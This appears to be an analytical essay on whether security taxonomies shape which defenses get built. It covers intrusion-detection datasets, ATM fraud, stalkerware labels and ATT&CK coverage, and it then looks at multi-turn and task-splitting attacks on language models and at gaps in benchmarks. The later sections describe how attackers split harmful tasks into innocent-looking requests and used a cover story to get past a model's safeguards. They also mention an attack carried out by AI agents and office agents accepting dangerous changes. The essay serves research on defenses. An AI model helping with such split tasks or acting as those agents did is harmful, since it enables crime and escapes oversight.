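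Nobody ran a second programme with different categories to compare with the DARPA tests, and other causes could also explain the detectors that people built. Signature systems that judged one connection at a time were on sale before 1998, and they were popular because one machine could watch the traffic of many others without much computation.

The evaluations' longest-lasting effect may have come from a dataset made by processing part of the 1998 data. KDD, an academic conference on data mining, used it for a 1999 contest that attracted 24 entrants. Each record summarised one connection, and the entrants had to classify it as normal or as one of the laboratory's four categories of attack. Some columns counted recent connections to the same machine, which helped a classifier detect a flood. But the records left out addresses and times, so nobody could use them to trace a break-in from one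 session to the next.

More than 160 sites had downloaded the original recordings by the time Haines and colleagues wrote about extending them. The KDD version was much easier to use, because a student with no network and little knowledge of security could download a table and train a classifier on it. Researchers did this for more than two decades. In 2009 one team found that about three-quarters of the records were duplicates and released a cleaned-up version, which also became popular. The cleaned-up version kept the same four categories and the single connection as the unit of analysis.

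Here the categories and the unit do seem to have steered what people built, since a classifier trained on this table could not learn any other unit. They mostly steered academics who wanted a convenient benchmark. A company protecting a real network had its own traffic, with addresses and times, and could link sessions if it was willing to pay for the storage and analysts.

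## Do categories cause defenses to be built?

The claim that categories steer security work in general is much larger than anything the KDD table can show. It has four steps:

1. The categories that researchers choose decide what they measure.
2. What they measure decides what engineers build.
3. The common categories judge acts singly.
4. Compositional threats therefore get less defense than they warrant.

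The first three steps don't fully support the fourth. They show at most that compositional threats get less defense than they would under different categories, and that amount could still be adequate. Showing that these threats get too little defense also requires an estimate of the harm they cause. Testing the third step requires counting what existing benchmarks evaluate. The first two steps apply to every kind of threat, so cases from outside AI can test them.

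A defense that matches a category does not show that the category caused it, because other causes could produce the same match. Companies may build whatever customers will pay for. They may prefer defenses that are easy to test, and researchers may prefer certain categories for the same reason. The law may decide who pays for the damage from an attack, and so who tries to prevent it. Or an attack may be common enough to attract both researchers and engineers.

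### Bowker and Star on classification

The general theory behind the first two steps comes from sociology. *Sorting Things Out* (1999), by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, argues that classifications shape people's work and lives, usually without anyone noticing. One of its cases is the Nursing Interventions Classification, a list of what nurses do for patients, developed by researchers at the University of Iowa. Hospital records had captured little of this work. Once a task has a name and a code, a hospital can count how often nurses do it, study whether it helps and budget for it. A task without a code is easier to cut, because no record shows that anyone did it. But managers could also use the codes to monitor and ration nurses' time.

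Bowker and Star used the word "convergence" for a process in which people change their work to fit categories and also change the categories to fit their work. If they are right, categories and defenses will usually match, and we can't tell from the match which came first.

Some of their most powerful examples also had a state behind them. Under apartheid, a South African's official race determined where they could live, because the government enforced the classification. A taxonomy in a security journal has no such power until a buyer or regulator adopts it or it becomes part of a popular benchmark. Most businesses ignored the Orange Book's labels even though the US government backed them.

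### Cash machines and the military threat model

Banks got much of their cryptography from the military. When companies developed cash machines, they brought in experts from government to help protect customers' PINs. By the 1980s the industry agreed on a threat model in which criminals had the skills of a government signals agency and would break the encryption or tamper with messages between the machine and the bank.

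In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson (1993) compared this model with what criminals had done. He was advising hundreds of customers who were suing British banks over "phantom withdrawals", withdrawals on their statements that they said they had never made. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, and read victims' statements and the published literature. A later version of the paper reports that only two of the hundreds of documented failures involved skilled attacks. In one, a telephone engineer in Japan recorded card details and PINs from a phone line. In the other, technicians reprogrammed a communications device to approve every withdrawal at a machine where their accomplices were waiting.

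The main causes of phantom withdrawals were program bugs, theft of cards from the post and theft by bank staff. In Cambridge, about 4,000 people opened accounts every October, and their cards and PINs arrived in college pigeonholes that anyone could reach. Encryption doesn't protect a customer when a thief has both the card and the PIN. Anderson's bank couldn't send a card by recorded delivery, because the designers of its system had not anticipated the need.

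Working encryption was probably not the only reason skilled attacks were rare, since many banks had not installed it properly. Some networks encrypted PINs badly or not at all. At least 1,000 US banks processed their own transactions, but salesmen told Anderson that by late 1990 only 300 processing centres had bought security modules, the tamper-resistant devices meant to protect the keys. Criminals had plenty of weak encryption to attack but mostly used easier methods. Anderson's figures are limited because they count failures rather than money lost, and because many of the cases came to him through a lawsuit against the banks.

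The order of events supports steering, because the threat model came before anyone had much experience of cash-machine fraud and so can't have been based on a record of it. But the encryption came at the same time as the threat model. According to the later version of *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, people in the 1970s built systems with whatever security technology they had, without a clear idea of what they were trying to achieve. A bank that had just hired cryptographers would probably have used cryptography under any threat model, so the hiring may have caused both the threat model and the encryption.

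Comparing the US with Britain shows how much liability law mattered. In 1980 a customer denied making a withdrawal, and a New York court believed the customer over the bank's expert. The Federal Reserve then required US banks to refund disputed transactions unless they could prove fraud by the customer. US banks later installed video cameras in many of their machines, which could show who had made a withdrawal. British banks could tell customers they were lying or had been careless, and one bank even had a police constable prosecuted after he complained about six withdrawals. The whole industry shared the same threat model, so it can't explain why American banks had more reason to buy cameras, but the difference in liability can.

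The law also changed what British banks measured. Branch staff turned away people who complained, and the banks kept no central record of complaints. In June 1992 the minister responsible for banking said that errors affected at most two of the three million daily cash-machine transactions. The lawsuit pushed that estimate up in stages to one transaction in 34,000, or about 88 a day. This supports the first step of the argument, because banks that treated every complaint as the customer's mistake had no reason to count their own errors. However, lawyers got the count changed without a new taxonomy.

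The encryption industry also benefited from ease of measurement, because a government laboratory can certify a device much more easily than it can certify that a clerk will ask for identification before printing a new PIN. Anderson argued that vendors were selling the wrong products and that governments encouraged this by certifying them. He also cited a survey of US Defense Department organisations, which found that certified components had made designers complacent. They picked a security class and copied its description into the specification for the whole system instead of working out what the system needed. This is a more direct example of steering than anything in the cash-machine evidence, because the designers used the category's description as their plan.

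### Stalkerware and "not-a-virus"

Stalkerware is software that a person, often a partner or former partner, secretly installs on someone else's phone or computer to read their messages, track their location or record their calls. *A Stalker's Paradise*, by Freed, Palmer and colleagues, reports research with 89 participants on how abusive partners use technology. Many of the attacks were unsophisticated by the standards of security researchers; an abuser who can pick up the phone while its owner is asleep doesn't need to break into it remotely.

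Rahul Chatterjee, who set up a clinic in Wisconsin for victims of partner violence, told L&S Magazine that security researchers assume attackers don't know the victim personally, and that this assumption fails when the attacker is the victim's partner. Partner violence also changes which defense is safe. Antivirus programs normally delete what they find, but *Stalkerware poses particular challenges to anti-virus products* (Grooten, 2019) points out that deleting stalkerware alerts the abuser that someone has noticed it, which could lead to further abuse.

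The makers of these apps present them as tools for parents and employers. *IPV spyware*, a set of slides on a 2018 study, describes how researchers installed such apps on a phone and tested whether anti-spyware apps would find them. The researchers had identified 40 apps that claimed to be able to do this, and judged none good enough because they did not treat dual-use software as a threat. Stalkerware makers can exploit that gap. *Comparing User Perceptions of Anti-Stalkerware Apps with the Technical Reality* (2022) reports that they often rebrand their products as parental control.

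For years, the antivirus company Kaspersky grouped legal spyware with advertising software and flagged both as "not-a-virus". On April 3, 2019, it introduced a "Privacy Alert" that warned phone owners that an app might be monitoring them, as announced in *Could Someone be Spying on You Through Your Phone?* (2019). Motherboard reports that the change followed lobbying by Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

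Kaspersky could already find these apps under the old category. By its own count, it detected stalkerware on 58,487 phones in 2018, the year before the change. The category instead affected the message to the phone's owner. Kaspersky later acknowledged that people may take "not-a-virus" to mean that an app is fine.

The testing laboratory AV-Comparatives worked with EFF to measure stalkerware detection. AV-Comparatives' *Stalkerware Test 2020* (2020) covered ten Android and ten Windows products in November 2019 and again in May 2020. SoS-VO's *Stalkerware Detection Rates Are Improving Across Antivirus Products* gives the results of both rounds, and AV-Comparatives' *Stalkerware Test 2025* (2025) gives more recent results.

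| Date of test | Android products | Windows products |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 30% to 95% detected | No product above 70% |
| May 2020 | Nine of ten products detected 75% to 95% | All at least 70%, four at 100% |
| September 2025 | 53% to 100% detected | Not tested |

Detection clearly improved within six months. But both early rounds came after Kaspersky reclassified stalkerware, and the laboratory began testing stalkerware detection only in 2019, so it has no comparable score from before. Kaspersky itself showed no improvement on Android. Kaspersky (2020) reports that its product scored 95% both times, which left almost no room to do better. Coalition Against Stalkerware's *Antiviruses Detect Stalkerware More Effectively Than Before* counts nine of the ten Android products as improved, which leaves Kaspersky's as the exception.

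Kaspersky's competitors may have improved at detecting stalkerware without changing their labels. About six months after introducing its alert, Kaspersky wrote that most antivirus companies still used "not-a-virus" or something similar. In 2025, most of the 13 products that AV-Comparatives tested still showed only generic messages such as "Potential unwanted app detected", although eight of the 13 caught at least 88% of the stalkerware.

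Sample sharing between companies may better explain the early gains. EFF, several security companies and groups that support survivors founded the Coalition Against Stalkerware in November 2019, the month of the first test, and sharing samples was one of its aims. A company that receives a copy of an app can detect it under any label. The testing may also have helped, since few companies want a published score as low as 30%.

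A rise in actual risk is hard to separate from better detection. Kaspersky's *The State of Stalkerware in 2019* (2021) reports that the number of its mobile users with stalkerware rose from 4,483 in January 2019 to 11,052 in December. More people may have been spying on their partners, or the company may have become better at finding the apps. But a sudden rise in risk doesn't explain the timing of the new alert, because data that hackers stole from two stalkerware companies in 2017 had already shown their apps on 130,000 devices.

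The law constrained the defense. Selling stalkerware is often legal, and Kaspersky wrote that companies could not simply mark all of it as malicious and delete it automatically. Money and researchers' interests probably also mattered. Grooten observes that stalkerware rarely has properties that excite malware researchers.

Later results are uneven. G Data was the only product to detect everything in 2021, but it caught only 65% in 2025 (EFF, 2025). Google Play Protect, which comes with many Android phones, caught 53%, and some stalkerware comes with instructions for switching it off. EFF also found fewer distinct stalkerware products on the market, which makes a high score easier to get. It suggests that regulators may have driven some out, or that people who want to track a partner may have switched to cheap Bluetooth tags.

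The category seems to have had more influence on what happens after detection. A program that treats stalkerware as ordinary malware would delete it, and one that treats it as unwanted software may give the owner no reason to worry. A designer who starts from the danger to the victim will have the program explain what the app can do and let the victim decide when to remove it. None of the products tested in 2025 removed stalkerware automatically, but only the one from Kaspersky, which had changed its category for stalkerware six years earlier, warned that uninstalling it immediately could have consequences. This is only one company, and it may have changed both the category and the warning because its staff cared more about the problem.

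### What "coverage" of ATT&CK means

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue has far more commercial influence than any stalkerware label. It describes attacks at three levels. A tactic is the attacker's goal at some stage, such as stealing passwords. A technique is a general way of achieving that goal. A procedure is what a particular group did on a particular machine. Version 11 of the catalogue for businesses had 14 tactics and 191 techniques.

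Companies use the catalogue to judge endpoint products, which look for attacks on individual computers. Most of these products still rely on rules, such as one that raises an alarm when someone runs a Windows tool in a way that erases logs. The vendor's analysts label each rule with the techniques they think it detects. Virkud (2024) explains that 90% "coverage" of ATT&CK means only that a product has at least one rule for 90% of the techniques.

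That number can be misleading. Suppose a catalogue has ten techniques, attackers can carry out each one in 20 ways, and each rule catches one of those ways. A product with one rule per technique has 100% coverage and catches 10 of the 200 ways. A rival with 15 rules for each of five techniques has 50% coverage but catches 75.

Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, examined the rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, as they stood in October 2022. They found strong support for the first step of the argument. In a 2020 survey they cite, 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to evaluate the products they had deployed. At least 19 vendors had used ATT&CK in advertising. Staff at a company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that their customers often took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".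 MITRE advises against treating ATT&CK as a checklist.

Carbon Black covered 55% of the techniques in the catalogue, Splunk 52% and Elastic 48%. No product had a rule for 53 of the 191 techniques. If measurement also decided what vendors built, they should have covered the whole catalogue, especially since a single weak rule is enough to claim coverage of a technique.

To find out why, three of the researchers read MITRE's descriptions of those 53 techniques and recorded likely reasons, sometimes more than one for the same technique. For 21 techniques, the suggested detection method did not work well, often because it would raise too many false alarms. Thirteen involved systems other than the customer's own computers, and eight took place on outside platforms, such as an attacker reading a company's social media pages. The vendors didn't supply these reasons, but most are hard to dispute.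 For example, an endpoint product can't detect a stranger browsing a public website.

The uneven distribution of rules also suggests that vendors weren't just trying to cover every technique in the catalogue. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, while about a tenth of all techniques had a single rule. The three vendors had similar priorities, with rank correlations between 0.63 and 0.74, where 1 would mean an identical order. How common an attack is and how easy it is to detect can explain this pattern, but the catalogue can't, because it gives every technique one entry.

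Some rules do seem to serve mainly to fill gaps in coverage. When Virkud and colleagues counted only rules that vendors rated high risk or above, coverage fell to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic. Vendors may have written low-risk rules to improve their coverage, or because a low-risk alert can help an analyst who is already investigating. Marketing can't be the only reason for broad coverage, because Sigma, a free collection of rules from many contributors, covered 79% of the techniques, though its rules may not go through the same quality checks.

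The labels are unreliable. The researchers identified 37 threats, such as particular pieces of malware, that appeared in the rules of at least two of the products. No two products agreed on even one technique for 19 of these threats, and the products agreed completely on only one threat. Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules for suspicious use of the same Windows tool, but Elastic labelled the behaviour as a way of controlling the machine and Splunk labelled it as a way of stealing data. Two companies that had started from those different attacker goals would probably not have written almost the same rule. More likely, analysts noticed the behaviour, wrote a rule and then chose a label. The researchers studied only the finished labels, so they can't confirm this.

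Four of the 53 uncovered techniques required a product to follow a chain of events, which rule-based systems often can't do. Virkud and colleagues write that rules "typically encode isolated behaviors". Evaluators who use the catalogue can still measure how products handle whole attacks. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) reanalyses several years of MITRE's product tests using graphs of whole attacks that show how the steps connect. Coverage is more popular than this kind of analysis partly because it is a single number that non-experts think they understand.

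### Categories made to fit a tool

Sometimes researchers choose categories after a defense has been built. In *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, Tsipenyuk, Chess and McGraw (2005) sorted programming errors that lead to security flaws, using terms from biology. A "phylum" is a specific error, such as writing past the end of a buffer, and a "kingdom" is a group of related errors, such as failures to check input. They limited themselves to seven kingdoms, plus one for problems outside the source code, because they believed people can keep track of about seven things.

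Static analysis tools can detect every coding error in the taxonomy by inspecting the code. Two of the three researchers worked at Fortify Software, which sold such a tool. They don't describe detectability as a condition for including an error, and they say they chose errors that mattered to business developers, based on published work, colleagues and customers. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if the tools could find everything in a taxonomy developed independently of them. More likely, the company knew what its product could detect and organised that knowledge.

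A buyer who didn't know this history might see a published taxonomy and a tool that detects every error in it, and wrongly assume that engineers had built the tool to meet the taxonomy. They might also overestimate what the tool does for them. Tsipenyuk and colleagues estimate that roughly half of all security defects enter a program in its source code, so the taxonomy leaves out most of the other half, including mistakes in a system's design.

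Starting from a tool was legitimate. The researchers wanted to teach programmers, who learn more from an error that a tool can point out in their own code than from an abstract one. They also hoped that a better classification would lead to better tools, so they expected influence in both directions, much as Bowker and Star did. When categories come first, tools based on them can take a long time to appear, as happened with the categories from the Protection Analysis project.

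### Which comparison would separate cause from correlation?

Of these cases, the cash machines come closest to isolating a cause, but that cause is liability. The endpoint study is good evidence against the strong version of the second step, since vendors had a financial reason to cover every technique and still left about half uncovered. It can't rule out a weaker influence, because it examined the rules at only one date. The stalkerware category has a clear start date, but the test scores from before then are missing.

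A convincing study would compare companies that adopted a category with similar companies that did not, before and after the change. If $A$ is the adopters' average detection rate and $B$ is the others', the estimated effect is

$$(A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}).$$

Suppose companies that adopted the stalkerware category improved from 50% to 85%, while the others improved from 50% to 75%. We would credit the category with only 10 of the adopters' 35 percentage points, because shared samples, new laws and publicity would have helped both groups. The estimate would still be too high if the adopters were already planning to work harder on the problem. Comparing stalkerware with other "unwanted" software that the same companies did not reclassify would help check for this.

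Researchers might still be able to recover some of the missing scores by running archived antivirus products from 2018 against stalkerware from the same year, although any product that depended on its maker's servers would no longer work as it did then.

ATT&CK offers a better opportunity, because MITRE publishes the catalogue in numbered versions and the rules of Splunk, Elastic and Sigma are public. Researchers could count the rules that detect a behaviour before and after it gets its own entry. They would have to check what each rule does and ignore its label, since a vendor can easily relabel an old rule. MITRE also adds only behaviour that it has verified in real attacks, and those attacks, rather than the new entry, may have prompted the new rules. To account for this, researchers could use a comparison group of behaviours that came to light at about the same time but that MITRE filed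 under existing techniques.

An experiment could rule out the rival explanations. Researchers could give several dozen teams of engineers the same set of past attacks, the same budget and the same deadline. Half the teams, chosen at random, would receive the attacks sorted by the attacker's goal, and the other half would receive them sorted by what a monitor could observe. The researchers would then test each team's detector on attacks no team had seen. This would answer the question that McHugh could only speculate about after the DARPA evaluations. It would show whether categories can steer engineers who face no pressure from customers or lawsuits, but commercial engineers might still respond more to those pressures than to the categories.

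## Are compositional and multi-turn threats neglected?

Even if such an experiment showed that categories influence which defenses engineers build, it would not test the last two steps of the argument, which are that each act is judged separately under the common categories and that compositional threats therefore get less defense than they warrant.

### When little research is neglect

A shortage of research on a threat is neglect only if the threat warrants more. Few engineers study how to protect cash machines from meteorites, for example, but this isn't neglect because the risk is so small.

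Sociologists such as David Hess and Scott Frickel use the term "undone science" for research that governments, companies and universities leave unfunded or unfinished but that people outside them think is worth doing. Stalkerware testing fit this description until AV-Comparatives took it up in 2019.

The concept helps explain why a gap persists, but it can't show that filling this gap would do more good than filling another. For that, researchers need to estimate the expected harm:

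$$\text{expected harm per year} = N \times p \times h$$

The total harm from a type of attack depends on the number of attempts, the share that succeed against current defenses, and the average harm from a success. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask a model outright for help with a crime and 2% succeed, while 50 people split the same task into harmless-looking pieces and half of them succeed. Splitting then produces 25 successes and asking outright produces 20, so a developer who studies only direct requests is missing the bigger threat. If only ten people split the task, five succeed, and the developer may have its priorities right. A benchmark can estimate the success rate, but the answer in this example depends on the number of attempts. The developer also needs to know whether more work would reduce the harm, because money may be better spent elsewhere if a serious threat has no affordable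 defense.

Existing safety benchmarks provide little information about severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly on the share of tests a model passes or fails. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each type of request by how often real users make that type of request. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxic language. Hateful requests were nearly three times as common in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The expected number of unrefused requests per 100,000 queries is therefore about seven for hate and one for self-harm. This method would be hard to apply to harmful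 tasks split across conversations, because the pieces look like ordinary requests and nobody can tell which of them belong together.

### A 2026 audit of attack benchmarks

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) systematically searched for gaps in the testing of attacks on language models. The researchers, who work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, took 932 papers published between 2023 and the first half of 2026 from a public database. They used an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from the papers. Some attacks appeared under several names, and one had 29. After merging these, the researchers had 2,521 distinct attacks.

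They sorted these into 507 types, including 106 that none of the papers mentioned but that they knew from other work or reasoned must exist. They then placed every type in a grid with four rows for the attacker's targets and six columns for techniques, each defined by the defense it gets past. "Obfuscation", for example, disguises a request so that an input filter misses it. The table gives the number of attack types in each cell, with a tick where at least one of three main benchmarks tests that combination.

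| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images, audio or video | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden output | 78 ✓ | 108 ✓ | 125 ✓ | 53 ✓ | 0 | 13 |
| Control of tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 ✓ | 0 |
| Private information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 ✓ | 13 |
| Disrupted service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench, which tests whether models resist harmful requests, covers the four ticked cells in the top row, two of them only partially. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test AI agents, both cover the other two ticked cells. Together, the three benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells, or 25%. Three more benchmarks added none, and no benchmark in the audit tested attacks that disrupt a service, such as tricking a model into running up a huge bill.

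The 25% figure gives every cell equal weight. If we count attack types instead, the benchmarks cover about 80%, because they test the combinations that researchers have studied most. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure, arguing that the higher one reflects how much researchers have studied a threat rather than how important it is. Their objection is fair, but counting cells doesn't measure importance either.

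A grid can misplace a threat. Iyer and colleagues found no attack type for the cell where indirect injection steals private information, although two of their benchmarks test such attacks. The email assistant that sends private data to a stranger is another example. Their grid gives each attack type only one cell, so they probably filed these attacks under control of tools.

The sorting was fairly accurate. Reviewers judged 92% of 200 sampled classifications correct. Two experts working separately on 115 attacks chose the same cell for 86% of them, and a second AI model chose the same cell as the first for 80.5% of the 200. To check the extraction, an expert read 13 papers and found that Gemini had picked up 76 of the 85 attacks in them and invented none. The nine it missed were all lesser-known attacks, the kind that a search for neglected threats most needs to find.

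These errors hardly affect the benchmark count, because the researchers placed the benchmarks by reading their documentation. The choice of sources is a bigger limitation. When Iyer and colleagues checked their database against an independent survey, it contained only eight of the survey's 26 relevant attack papers, though their taxonomy already included the techniques from the other 18. They also audited only six benchmarks, while *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195. Their own evidence on disrupted services includes *BenchOverflow* (2026), which measures how plain prompts can make models produce too much text. The audit therefore shows only that six well-known benchmarks leave at least 18 cells untested, and other benchmarks may test those cells.

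The grid's main weakness on compositional threats is that it has no axis for turns, requests or accounts. Multi-turn manipulation appears only as one of several forms of deception, alongside role-play. Composite attacks, which combine techniques, make up two of the 507 types. Iyer and colleagues count HarmBench's coverage of persuasion as full because five methods each produce persuasive or deceptive prompts. A developer could fill all 24 cells with single-message tests and the audit would show complete coverage, so it can omit the same threats as the benchmarks it examines.

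### How many datasets contain conversations?

Other surveys have a similar omission. The fields in Solanke's catalogue include each benchmark's task, size, language and licence, but not its number of turns. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024. It counts 88 with chat-style prompts, 24 with multiple-choice questions and nine with unfinished sentences, but doesn't separate single questions from conversations.

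The available counts are therefore partial. *MultiBreak* (2026), a new multi-turn benchmark, cites nine single-turn jailbreak benchmarks and four multi-turn ones. It criticises the four as small extensions of single-turn datasets or as synthetic data with limited coverage. These counts come from a list of related work, not a census, and developers of a new benchmark have a reason to stress the faults of older ones.

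The multi-turn datasets are also mostly small. Seven of those listed in *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on conversations with language models, range from 30 to 4,053 entries, and only two have more than 600. By comparison, *Defensive M2S* (2026) describes a single-turn safety dataset with 333,000 question-answer pairs. A hundred realistic conversations may reveal more than thousands of near-copies, but small collections tend to cover few tactics. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) reports that no single collection covers all the known multi-turn strategies. In one collection, every attack is exactly five turns long.

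Tests of guardrail models also tend to neglect multi-turn threats. GuardBench's leaderboard uses more than 30,000 prompts in each of five languages and more than 33,000 single-turn conversations. A company would not raise its score on this leaderboard by training its guardrail to follow long conversations.

Tests of AI agents are different. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, examined 40 benchmarks and recorded what each one judges:

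- 16 judge whether the agent took a particular forbidden action.
- 10 judge the outcome of a complete task.
- 11 look for a pattern of unsafe behaviour across several scenarios.
- 3 look for a disposition, such as a tendency to scheme.

So 24 of the 40 judge more than a single action, which contradicts the claim that the common categories judge each action on its own. But this is weaker evidence of attention to compositional threats than it appears. A benchmark that looks for patterns may only add up failures from separate scenarios, each of which would count as a failure on its own. A benchmark that judges outcomes may give the agent an openly harmful task, as AgentHarm, one of the best known, does with tasks that need two to eight tools. An agent can pass by recognising at the start that the request is harmful, which is impossible when every request looks innocent.

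### Attackers who help each other

Research on attacks against machine-learning models also tends to treat each attack separately. *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Duddu, He et al., 2026) found that earlier surveys covered risks such as data poisoning, privacy loss and model theft in isolation, or examined how defenses interfere with one another. None had organised what is known about colluding attackers, who coordinate so that the results of one attack improve another.

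In one example, an attacker sends a model many queries while looking for an input that fools it. Most of the answers don't help, and the attacker would normally throw them away. But someone else could use them to train a copy of the model, so the two attackers could share the cost of the queries, or one could sell the data to the other. A defender who estimates each attacker's budget separately would underestimate what they can do together.

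Duddu and colleagues developed a way to predict which attacks would help each other. For attacks on a finished model, they listed the information each one reveals, such as the make-up of the training data, and the information each one requires. If one attack reveals what another requires, the first may help the second. They used this method to identify combinations that nobody had explored and confirmed five of them in experiments.

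This supports the claim that studying attacks one at a time hides some threats. However, individual papers had already demonstrated particular forms of collusion, but there was no general account of it. The survey also covers attackers who poison models, copy them or extract data from them, but it offers little guidance on a group of people who each ask a chatbot one innocent question and then compare answers.

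### What known incidents show

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that had used its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and said the group had targeted about thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes how the attackers divided a complex cyberattack into phases and subtasks and ran them over multiple interactions.

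The attackers had also told the model that it worked for a legitimate security company running defensive tests. That cover story may have been enough to get some of the steps past the model's safeguards, so the case shows that capable attackers do split tasks, but not how much the splitting achieved.

OpenAI had described a simpler case the month before. Its models refused direct requests from Russian-speaking criminals for malicious software, so the criminals asked for ordinary-looking pieces of code and assembled them. This is closer to pure task splitting and fits Brown and colleagues' finding that splitting is most useful against models that refuse the most. The attack by OpenAI's own agents in July 2026 remains the clearest case of cooperation, although no human attacker organised it.

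Most known misuse is much cruder than compositional or multi-turn attacks. Nahema Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied about 200 reported incidents of generative AI misuse from January 2023 to March 2024. Most, such as deepfakes and fake personas, relied on easily accessible features and required little technical skill. The criminals who stole bank cards from pigeonholes and the man who used wigs to fool an identity check also needed little technical skill. A defender who read only these cases would put most of the money into stopping simple abuse.

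However, the incident record is biased, especially for split tasks. The public can see a deepfake of a politician, but nobody outside an AI company can see that the answers to one customer's forty harmless questions together explain how to make a weapon. If the customer used several accounts, the company may not see it either. A low count of such incidents is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. The record is also biased in the other direction, because a state espionage campaign makes a more interesting report than fake dating profiles do, and a company that catches such a campaign has good reason to publicise it.

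### New tests and defenses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have been catching up quickly on whatever they overlooked earlier. Li and colleagues found only two agent-safety benchmarks from 2023, and the sharpest growth came in 2025. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* presents a test set of 14,038 conversations, 5,856 of them attacks. To test for false alarms, the set also includes harmless conversations that resemble attacks, for example because they are long or change subject.

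*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether office agents will accept a dangerous change after a run of routine ones. Each of its 157 scenarios uses a set of files that persists between requests. An agent fails only if it leaves a file in a state the researchers defined in advance as unsafe, whatever it replies. Across nine models the failure rate was 44.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, failing 20.5% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did worst, at 92.9%. The overall rate can't show that the gradual approach caused the failures, since some models might have accepted the dangerous request straight away. Many of the scenarios also aren't strictly compositional, because a later request carries the risk and a good monitor could object to it without seeing the earlier ones.

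Kothamasu and colleagues argue that splitting the tasks in older benchmarks into separate requests gives misleading results, because some pieces still look harmful and others don't resemble anything a real attacker would request. Their benchmark, DecompBench, starts from 101 hand-written plans in which no single step achieves the harm. It has 253 tasks, such as tampering with audit records or invoices, and an AI model divides each one into an average of six requests. Leading commercial agents usually refused the whole task but refused far fewer of the separate requests, so they often completed the harmful task.

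To check that the pieces looked harmless, the researchers gave them one at a time to three guardrail models, which passed about 97% of them. But if a guardrail judges each piece independently, the chance that it passes all six pieces of a task is $0.97^6 \approx 0.83$. It would flag at least one piece in about one task in six, so those tasks would not be compositional for that guardrail.

Defenses have changed too. *X-Boundary* (2025) trains models to resist multi-turn jailbreaks without making them less useful, and *Defensive M2S* trains guardrails on compressed versions of whole conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that several deployed moderation systems now read the context of a conversation instead of isolated messages. It also found that conversation length is confounded with the thing being tested in CoSafe, an existing multi-turn dataset,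 so a detector could score well partly by measuring length.

### Three threats, three answers

Multi-turn misuse no longer looks neglected. Researchers have built several benchmarks for it and defenses specifically against it, and some commercial filters read whole conversations. AI companies also have a strong incentive to keep working on it, because a multi-turn jailbreak produces a forbidden answer that anyone can post online to embarrass them. The remaining weaknesses are mostly in the quality of the tests. Popular leaderboards that still use single exchanges may slow progress but haven't prevented it.

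There is a stronger case that split tasks are neglected. Capable attackers have used them, and improving a model's refusals does little to stop them. The few tests designed for split tasks are recent, and monitors that compare a user's requests still raise many false alarms. To study how a harmful project is spread over weeks, outside researchers need the histories of real users, which AI companies hold and mostly shouldn't publish, so Brown and colleagues had to simulate theirs. This resembles undone science, but the cause is data privacy and ownership, which a new taxonomy wouldn't change.

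Nobody has published the numbers needed to tell whether split tasks are neglected in the full sense. A company could estimate them by searching a sample of its stored histories for a few severe harms and reporting how many suspicious sequences it found, without releasing any conversations. If it found almost none among millions of users, the current level of research might be about right for now.

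Whether threats from groups are neglected depends on whether the members are people or AI agents. Very little research addresses people who divide a task among their own accounts, but it would be premature to call this neglect, because there is little evidence that people do it often. Groups of AI agents have received more attention, and nine of the 40 benchmarks in Li and colleagues' review are devoted to interactions between agents. But the July 2026 attack showed that such groups can cause serious trouble at a leading company, while no comparable incident involving colluding chatbot users has come to light, so if one of the two areas deserves more money, it is research on groups of agents.

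### Better categories and what they would cost

The easiest improvement is for benchmark developers to state which risks they leave out. Yu and colleagues found that developers had done this for only 72 of 210 benchmarks. They suggest that developers disclose when a jailbreak benchmark excludes multi-turn manipulation, which would take one sentence. The disclosure would stop some customers from mistaking a good score for general safety, but somebody would still have to build the missing test.

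Another option is to cross several axes, so that a taxonomy records how much activity an attack spans as well as its target and technique. Dividing each of Iyer and colleagues' 24 cells into single requests, conversations and accounts would produce 72 cells. Adding three levels of attacker access would make 216, and a benchmark with 20 test cases per cell would need 4,320 cases. Many of the cells would describe attacks nobody has a reason to attempt. Labelling mistakes would also become more common. Iyer and colleagues' experts agreed on the cell for 86% of attacks. If they also agreed on the amount of activity 90% of the time, and the two judgements were independent, they would agree on both for about 77%.

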